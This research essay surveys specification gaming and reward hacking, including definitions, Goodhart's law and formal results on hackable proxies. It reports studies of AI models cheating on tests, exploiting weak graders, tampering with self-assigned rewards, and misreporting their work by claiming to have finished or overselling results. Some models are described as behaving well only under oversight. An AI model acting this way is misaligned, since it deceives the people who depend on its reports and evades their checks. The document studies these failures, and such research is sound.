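# Specification gaming by well-aligned agents

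## Agents, environments and specifications

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's literal instructions or scoring rules without delivering what the people who set them wanted. Early cases came mostly from simulated robots, evolutionary programs and agents that play video games. More recent ones involve language models that write software or handle email. One important claim is that the problem would remain even if the model were well aligned, meaning roughly that it tries to do what people want. Such a model still works from a score, a set of tests or a few lines of instruction, and any of these can be wrong. Judging this claim requires defining some terms, because researchers use several of the key words in more than one way.

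### Agents and rewards

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. The environment is everything the agent can observe and act on during a task, which may include files, tools, simulators and other agents. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might observe a room through a camera. Its actions are movement and suction, and its policy determines when to turn and when to clean.

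Reinforcement learning is a way to find a good policy by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase these numbers. In the standard formalism, the world is in state $S_t$ at time $t$, the agent takes action $A_t$, and the world moves to state $S_{t+1}$ with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$. The agent receives reward $R_t$ in each state, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

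Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The formalism assumes that designers can choose rewards so that getting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues question that assumption, and distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task people have in mind, from the observed reward, which is what the agent actually receives.

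### Turning a language model into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software that gives it a task, lets it call tools and feeds the results back. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software an agent harness. Anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

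Developers also train language models in this arrangement. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the procedure. The model gets a prompt that sets an objective and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. It attempts the task several times. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to favour the strategies that scored well. The task might be to fix a bug in a code repository, with a grader that runs the repository's tests, or to build a summary table in an imitation of Excel, with a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. In the common methods, the model learns from differences in score between attempts, so it learns nothing if they all pass or all fail. Training reinforces whatever behaviour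 earns the higher score, including behaviour nobody had in mind.

A lot therefore depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that reads only the message is using it as a proxy for the booking.

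### The cleaner and the cupboard

Suppose someone asks a cleaner to leave "no visible mess". The cleaner pushes everything into a cupboard and shuts the door.

The person's intended goal was a clean house with things in their places. An intended goal is the outcome that the people who set a task want, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is everything that defines an agent's task or is used to score what it did, including rewards, tests, instructions and the set-up of the task. Here it is one short instruction and a quick look round the room afterwards. "Visible mess" is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal, and the person who looks round the room is the grader. The cleaner has satisfied the specification without making the house any cleaner.

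People use proxies because the real goal is hard to check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the cleaning robot a stock example. Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out that a designer might ideally want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designer checks for visible dirt on the floor instead. For some tasks, a proxy that is easy to check works well. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) give the example of image classification, where making few errors on a set of labelled pictures is a good enough proxy for classifying pictures correctly in general. They argue that good proxies get harder to find as tasks become more complex.

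Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated the cleaner's situation as a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or put a rug over it. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor does not detect as dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy, the maximum, and 0 on the true reward. The policy that delivered dirt averaged 23.9 and 3.6. Their proxy scores were nearly the same, and covering dirt is less work. Osei then trained a small neural network for 500 episodes without access to the true reward. It ended with a proxy score of 23 and no deliveries.

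In a world this small the gap has an exact size. Every patch of dirt that stops looking dirty has ended up in the bin, under a rug, or in the robot's hands when time ran out, so that

proxy gain = dirt delivered + dirt covered + dirt picked up but never delivered.

Osei penalised the last two terms directly and added demonstrations of honest cleaning. The retrained robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four units. This improvement depended on the designer knowing in advance every way of cheating that the grid allowed, and Osei trained and tested the robot on one fixed layout.

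### The 2020 definition and Move 37

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave the usual definition in *Specification gaming* (2020): behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top.

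The definition does not mention motives. It covers the robot arm, which had no concept of stacking. Amodei and colleagues had made the same point about a flaw in a reward function. To the agent, the flaw is "simply how the environment works", and using it is a strategy like any other. Rudner and Toner retell the story of a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for handing in litter. The dolphin stored litter in a corner and tore off small pieces to hand in one by one. The definition also covers a student who copies homework, an example from Krakovna and colleagues, though the student presumably does know better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) takes the same approach to testing language models. It counts an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and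 it scores highly, so a count of such actions is not by itself evidence about what the agent was trying to do.

A surprising solution can also be a good one. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it used a type of move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalled that Go players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and human players have since learned from AlphaGo's style.

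Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of one spectrum. Both are unforeseen ways of scoring well. AlphaGo was scored on winning, which is what DeepMind wanted, while the Lego agent was scored on the height of one face of a block, which nobody wanted for its own sake. The same ingenuity produces a discovery when the specification is right and an exploit when it is wrong. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart, so an observer has to know the intended goal from somewhere other than the score.

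On a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ2-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the written policy it was working under. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, but Anthropic judges that the model found a better solution for the user. A real airline with that policy might disagree. A task can involve more than one party's intended goal, and whether an unexpected solution is welcome depends on which goal is used to judge it.

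### Incompetence, misgeneralised goals and tampering

Incompetence is usually easy to notice because it leads to a low score. A cleaner who cannot work the vacuum, for example, leaves the mess in plain view. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

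Incompetence and a bad specification are harder to tell apart in practice. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, found tasks that ask for a script without saying where to put it, although the tests require a particular location. As Anthropic notes, an agent can fail such a task through no fault of its own. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that frontier models collect high visible reward but do poorly on hidden safety objectives in simple grid tasks from safety research, without any training on those tasks. Some behaviour that looked safe, however, could come from misunderstanding the task.

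Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random positions, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

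At least in clear cases, the score distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming. An agent that games its reward function scores well on it, but the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin moved. Shah and colleagues say that feedback is incorrect in specification gaming but only underspecified in goal misgeneralisation, where several goals fit the training data equally well. Krakovna and colleagues, however, count the choice of training environment as part of the specification. On that reading, training on a thousand levels with the coin in the same place is also a flaw in the specification, and CoinRun falls somewhere between the two.

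Shah and colleagues do not settle the cause of one of their examples. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. The raters may have seen few such questions, and the model may have carried over a habit of giving informative answers from innocent ones. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred answers of this kind, in which case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy.

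Reward tampering means interfering with the score or the process that produces it, as if the cleaner had altered the inspection sheet. Everitt and colleagues define it as inappropriate influence on the reward process and explicitly exclude merely gaming a reward function. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a small example in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles and then graded them. When its own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside score was the reward, accuracy reached about 0.20. The model overrated its summaries by about 0.92 when its grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so more than half of the excess looks like ordinary overconfidence rather than an effect of the incentive.

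Authors disagree about how to classify tampering. Africa and Ting treat wireheading, an older word for it, as a subset of reward hacking, while Krakovna and colleagues list avoiding tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming. The distinction matters in practice because a better description of the task may fix gaming, whereas tampering calls for a system in which the agent cannot reach its own reward signal. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when an agent improperly influences the information that reaches the reward function. A robot that switches off its camera meets this definition, but one that lays a rug over the dirt is harder to classify because it changes both the room and what its sensor can detect.

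### What "reward hacking" means

Amodei and colleagues made "reward hacking" a standard term in 2016, when they listed it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their example was a cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes, which might disable its own vision, cover messes with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they cannot point out new messes. They argued that such cases share general causes, in reply to the natural objection that each bad reward function is one designer's mistake and the remedy is to be more careful. For instance, an agent often sees only part of what matters, and a complicated system has more places for a flaw. They counted tampering as a form of reward hacking that is particularly hard to avoid.

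The 2020 definition moved the emphasis from the reward to the whole specification. Many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, now use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. Others use "reward hacking" more narrowly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that it sometimes refers only to exploits during reinforcement learning and sometimes to any exploitation of a scoring rule, including by a deployed model. The most useful convention is to keep "reward hacking" for specification gaming where the specification is a reward or score. Under this convention, a cleaner who follows a careless instruction to the letter, with no reward or score involved, is gaming a specification but not reward hacking.

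Specification gaming has long occurred outside toy gridworlds. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, even though models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. Dharna and colleagues distinguish faults in the scoring rule from faults in the environment, though they call the boundary fuzzy because reward and environment together make up the task. If the rule rewards the wrong thing, the designer has to change what earns reward. If the rule is reasonable but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, the designer has to fix the environment.

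## What it means for a model to be well aligned

Whether a well-aligned model can game its specification depends on what "well aligned" means, and researchers use the phrase in several ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that they often disagree about what they are trying to align. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that judging whether a system is aligned requires specifying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. In the four senses that matter for specification gaming, a well-aligned model might behave well on alignment tests, try to do what the person giving the task wants, faithfully pursue whatever objective it receives, or share that person's goals and know them completely.

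### Four senses of "well aligned"

**Behaving well on alignment tests.** Researchers mostly judge alignment by behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any, so much research aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A model can meet this standard on alignment tests and still game specifications on tasks that the tests do not cover. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned release to date, but that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles to finishing a task.

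*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in almost every environment of a new benchmark and about 10% on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model. In a separate environment, however, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, and this fell to 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak scoring rule on an ordinary programming task. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they illustrate that an alignment test is itself a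 specification, which a model can satisfy without having the property the test was meant to measure.

**Intent alignment.** The researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help but can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job, but no more aligned. Christiano would likewise call an AI aligned if it bought apples for an operator who prefers oranges, as long as it did so because it thought the operator wanted apples.

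An intent-aligned model can therefore game a specification, but only by mistake. If it notices that the wording of a task differs from what the operator wants, it will do what the operator wants or ask. It can also misjudge whether to ask, since it has to weigh its confidence against how annoying a question would be. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI. We also can't infer what a model is trying to do from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it.

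**Faithfulness to the objective.** *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* describes one conception on which a system is aligned when it reliably executes the tasks its users set. If "the task" means the literal objective, executing it faithfully produces the gaming. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block collected exactly the reward its designers had written. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. They say that finding the loophole is a good sign for someone who only wants to know whether the algorithm works.

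Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have notation that makes this precise. They write $r^*(o)$ for how much the designer values an outcome $o$, and $\hat r(o)$ for the proxy reward the agent works with. Their agent knows its environment and chooses a policy

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_o \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\,\hat r(o),$$

where $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under policy $\pi$. What the designer gets is the same sum with $r^*$ in place of $\hat r$. The agent is perfectly faithful, but $r^*$ plays no part in its choice of policy. It has no reason to avoid an outcome that the proxy rates highly and the designer would hate.

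A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent that shared its principal's goals and knew them completely would maximise $r^*$ itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* traces misalignment to misspecified objectives and to gaps between what principals and agents know, and neither would affect this agent. It might fail for lack of skill, but it would not choose an exploit, because it would see that the exploit missed the goal and would care. However, when there are two principals, such as the airline and the customer in the flight-booking problem, a model that fully shares the goals of one may still game the other's specification.

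### The argument in steps

The case for a persistent risk has three premises:

1. Every practical specification omits or misweights something that matters.
2. Optimisation favours behaviour where the omission counts.
3. Good intentions in the model do not close the gap, because the model may misread the intention, its alignment training may not carry over to the task, or selection outside the model may favour exploits.

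So the risk of specification gaming persists even when the model is well aligned.

"Every" in premise 1 is too strong, since AlphaGo's objective, winning at Go, left nothing out. The premise is much more plausible for open-ended tasks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that even for stacking two blocks, a fuller specification would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. Some omissions never occur to anyone. For example, the designer of a traffic management system may assume, without realizing it, that the routing software has no security holes. A language model already knows a lot about what people usually want, so a short instruction can convey more to it than to a robot in a gridworld, but this only helps if the model acts on what it knows.

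Premise 2 depends on how good the optimiser is. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to the intended solution. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would probably do little damage, since even writing a change that anyone accepted would take considerable skill. An agent becomes dangerous when it is competent enough to push a measure such as the number of outages to an extreme. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this under stated conditions, and also that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes the same flawed proxy useful.

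Evidence from current models is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in cybersecurity exercises where a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, have a large effect. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* instead calls reward hacking a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models, rather than a result of particular training choices. The two views are compatible if premise 2 describes what happens when the optimiser improves and the objective stays fixed, since developers change both from one model to the next. However, AISI's result is evidence against a simple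 prediction that models will game more as they become more capable.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. A model may misread the intention. This may have happened when OpenAI's model Astra used a chess engine in a test of "your ability to play chess". *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) found that Astra used an engine in 20 of 20 games, but in only 1 of 10 when the prompt said "own reasoning" instead of "ability".

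Alignment training may also fail to carry over to other tasks. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking a safety rule still earns more reward on average after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle. Alignment training may not undo this, because an agent that can tell it apart from mission training can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models.

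Selecting among a model's runs can favour exploits even without further training. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which covers work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on hard tasks, describes AI reviewers judging long runs. Runs that cheated and oversold their work accomplished less but looked better. A user who keeps the best-looking of several runs will therefore tend to keep one that cheated, even if most runs were honest.

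The failure of alignment training to carry over is poor support for premise 3, because a model that behaves well only in situations resembling its alignment training does not have good intentions on the task at hand. This failure is a serious concern for models that have only passed alignment tests, but it gives no reason to expect an intent-aligned model to game its task. For intent-aligned models, premise 3 has to rest on misreading and selection.

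### Three cleaners

The cleaner who hears "no visible mess" and pushes everything into a cupboard could be any of three people.

One cleaner is indifferent. This cleaner knows the client wants things put away, but stuffs everything into the cupboard because that takes five minutes and will pass inspection. The cleaner follows the literal instruction and, if the client only ever glances round the room, will also have an excellent record, but makes no attempt to do what the client wants.

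Another cleaner is well-meaning but misinformed, and believes that the client is about to show the flat to a buyer and only needs it to look clear for an hour. One more sentence of explanation would have prevented the mistake, and on learning of it the cleaner would apologise and empty the cupboard. The behaviour still counts as gaming because the 2020 definition leaves out motives, even though the word suggests slyness.

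The last cleaner is also well-meaning, but works for an agency that ranks cleaners on visible mess. Suppose a flat has 30 things lying about, too many to put away properly in an hour. A careful cleaner puts 20 where they belong and leaves 10 in view. A second cleaner, just as sincere, learned in an earlier job that clients care most about a clear room, and puts all 30 in the cupboard. The agency photographs the room at the end of each visit, gives more work to the second cleaner and drops the first. After a year, all the agency's cleaners may be kind and hard-working, and still put everything in the cupboard.

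Taken alone, the agency's cleaner is just another misinformed cleaner, but explaining what the client really wants fixes the problem only for a cleaner outside the agency. The agency's cleaner also changes after the explanation, but then leaves 10 things in view, falls in the ranking and loses the job to somebody who still uses the cupboard. Even a cleaner who fully knew and shared the client's wishes would not last long there, so the agency has to change how it ranks people. For an AI system, the agency's role might be filled by a training algorithm, a company choosing between versions of a model, or a user choosing between attempts.

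All three cleaners leave the same full cupboard, so the outcome alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Telling such cases apart is hard with AI models too. Anthropic at first attributed a set of security incidents to models having wrong information about their situation, but after closer study judged that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. In the case that worried the company most, better evidence about the real situation made little difference to the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous, whereas a misinformed model would have responded sooner.

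If a model stops cheating once its instructions are clarified, that doesn't prove it had good intentions either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated, in 88% of the relevant episodes. When one sentence was added stating which requirement had priority, there was no cheating in 280 episodes across all seven models. This could mean that the models had been misinformed about what the user wanted, or that they didn't care but would obey any explicit order. Some of the agents' reasoning also reads like excuses. They accepted the prohibition in general but treated it as a rule for "the normal case", or called the tests "the source of truth".

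### The objection that the model was never aligned

A critic can reject the whole argument on the grounds that an aligned model is one that does what people want. By that definition, a model that hides the mess is not aligned, so the claim that well-aligned models may game their specifications contradicts itself. Defenders could weaken "aligned" until it is compatible with gaming, but then the claim is trivial, like saying that a safe car may have faulty brakes when "safe" only means that it passed an inspection. Either way, the critic concludes, people should work on better alignment and stop blaming the specification.

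Recent evidence gives this objection a lot of support. Redwood Research disputes the belief, which it says many people hold, especially at AI companies, that current models are genuinely trying to do what they are supposed to do. It reports that on large or hard-to-check tasks, the models stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and often cheated without making it clear. In a human colleague this would count as pathological dishonesty. AISI also saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then go ahead. Anyone who cites such cases as examples of well-aligned models gaming a specification can only mean by "well-aligned" that the models did well on alignment tests.

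But Redwood Research's explanation does not separate the model from the specification as clearly as the critic wants. Redwood Research expects that the main cause is poor incentives in reinforcement learning, created by how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If so, the models are misaligned because a flawed specification during training taught them to care about looking successful. Redwood Research also doubts that they have coherent misaligned goals, and suspects a jumble of habits that did well in training. "Indifferent" may not describe such a jumble any better than "misinformed" does.

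*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model. It recommends judging alignment against a target fixed in advance. Otherwise, anyone can cite a bad result as proof that the model was misaligned all along, and calling a model aligned doesn't help predict what it will do next. If the target is intent alignment, the misinformed cleaner meets it even though it fills the cupboard, so a well-aligned agent can game its specification without contradiction.

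A model can also behave well from bad motives. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. A well-known agent that circled for points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that solves a programming task properly only because it expects a grader to catch any shortcut is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Meinke thinks that current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking, and that they behave well under oversight but would behave badly when they expect graders to be absent or easy to fool. If this is right, the critic has a good case against many existing models, but it still does not follow that every model that games a specification has bad motives.

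### Knowing, wanting and being selected

A related objection is that a sufficiently capable system would understand what people mean. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* discusses the claim that it is a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than humans in every respect but has no common-sense understanding of them. The objection is more persuasive for current language models than it was for the Lego-stacking arm, which had no way of knowing what its designers wanted. A current model can explain why somebody who asks for a tidy room would be unhappy to find the mess hidden in a cupboard.

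The usual reply is that a system can understand what someone means without wanting to do it, just as the indifferent cleaner could know exactly what the client wants and not care. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the complexity of what people would have to get a superintelligent machine to want, and it now opens with a note rejecting some readers' view that it predicted such machines would fail to understand human values. Baum makes a similar point about present systems, which might explain safety rules well when asked and then fail to apply them during a task.

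But the objection is partly right for a model that really is trying to help. The misinformed cleaner lacked understanding, and a more capable model should misread fewer instructions and know better when to ask. Some mistakes will remain because nobody told the model a relevant fact, or because the client had not decided what they wanted. Better understanding also doesn't correct a bad selection process. An agency that ranks cleaners on visible mess will keep favouring those who hide it in cupboards, however well each cleaner understands the client and however much each one cares.

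Intent alignment therefore leaves open whether a model will game specifications. Few people would deny that a model can pass alignment tests and still game a specification, and a model that faithfully pursues a flawed objective will do so almost by definition. A model that shared and fully knew its principal's goals would never choose to game one. For intent-aligned models, the answer depends on how often well-meaning models misread their tasks and on what people select for. An experiment can help settle this only if there is some sign that the model was trying to help. The best sign would be that the model drops the exploit once it learns what the person wants, even when it has no reason to expect that anyone will check.

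## Why a proxy comes apart from its goal under optimisation

The first two premises are that practical specifications omit or misweight something that matters, and that optimisation favours behaviour where that error makes a difference. Neither depends on anyone's motives. Researchers have formalised both, and their proofs show which assumptions each premise requires, including assumptions about the agent.

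### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People now usually quote a later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind this breakdown. They imagine a regulator who wants some goal $G$ but can act only on a metric $M$, and so keeps the options where $M$ is high.

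Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If $M$ is $G$ plus random error, an option with a very high $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it probably also had a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, when height is only a rough guide to how well they play. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected value of an option that scores $m$ is

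$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances, an option that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and an option that scores 4 is worth 2. The scores are too high, but options with higher scores are still better on average. Anyone who knows the variances can correct the scores, so this form seems the easiest to fix.

How a proxy behaves under optimisation depends on the kind of error it contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large values of the goal, the metric and the goal correlate negatively among the top scores. The top of the ranking then consists mostly of options with very large errors. The paper's model adds the error to the goal, while *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's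 law* (2025) offers a formalisation that does not require the goal and the error to be independent.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between metric and goal changes at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, so damage predictions based on its readings will be wrong in the worst storms. In causal Goodhart, acting on the system breaks the relationship. A planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind.

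Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to kill them, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

Only the adversarial kind requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The planner with the windmills wants to generate electricity and still gets it wrong. Good intentions help here only if the planner notices that the wind is dropping, because a planner who looks only at the model will keep building.

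### Could a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could be so good that optimising it never makes things worse. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its proxy reward. They call the pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

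$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because no change that raises the robot's score leaves the owner worse off. A proxy can therefore safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

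This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, earns only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order, or one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is easiest for robots that may toss a coin at the start and then commit to one policy or another:

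1. Suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. A robot that follows the best with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise can reach any value in between.
2. For any policy $\pi$, some mixture has the same true reward as $\pi$, say with $p = a$. Some mixture also has the same proxy reward, say with $p = b$.
3. If $a$ and $b$ differ, take the mixture halfway between them. One reward ranks it above $\pi$ and the other ranks it below, so the pair is hackable after all.
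4. So $a$ equals $b$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues extend this result to policies that choose each action from the current state alone. It still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. But if the policies are restricted to a finite list, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, like the one that left out the kitchen.

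Premise 1 is weaker than the result makes it look. Nobody should expect to find a simplified proxy that is safe under every possible comparison of policies, but one bad comparison is enough to make a pair hackable, and training may never come across it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would rank that below clean dishes.

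### Objectives that leave something out

Supporting Premise 2 requires a reason to expect optimisation to find the places where the proxy and the goal differ. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason based on limited resources. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and getting more of one attribute eventually means accepting less of another.

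They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

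Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The designers' total is then 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, where all four attributes equal 5. One more unit of revenue would now mean losing about one unit of something else, but the objective includes only the gain. The system therefore keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. Over the whole process, the proxy rises from 6 to 14.1, while the designers' total rises from 18.8 to 20 and then falls to 14.1.

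Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation settles down, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little more of it in return for something that counts. The size of the loss depends on where the minimum lies, and in the recommender example it is limited. They also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for instance, if each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it uses.

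An objective can also include everything that matters but get one weight slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, gives an example with a terminal goal, which is what the designer wants, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward $M$, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose a proxy also gives a reward of $M/20$ for each step at the instrumental goal. If the agent could reach the terminal goal once every 100 steps, it would earn an average of $M/100$ per step. It would earn five times as much by staying at the instrumental goal, so it stays there and never pursues the terminal goal again.

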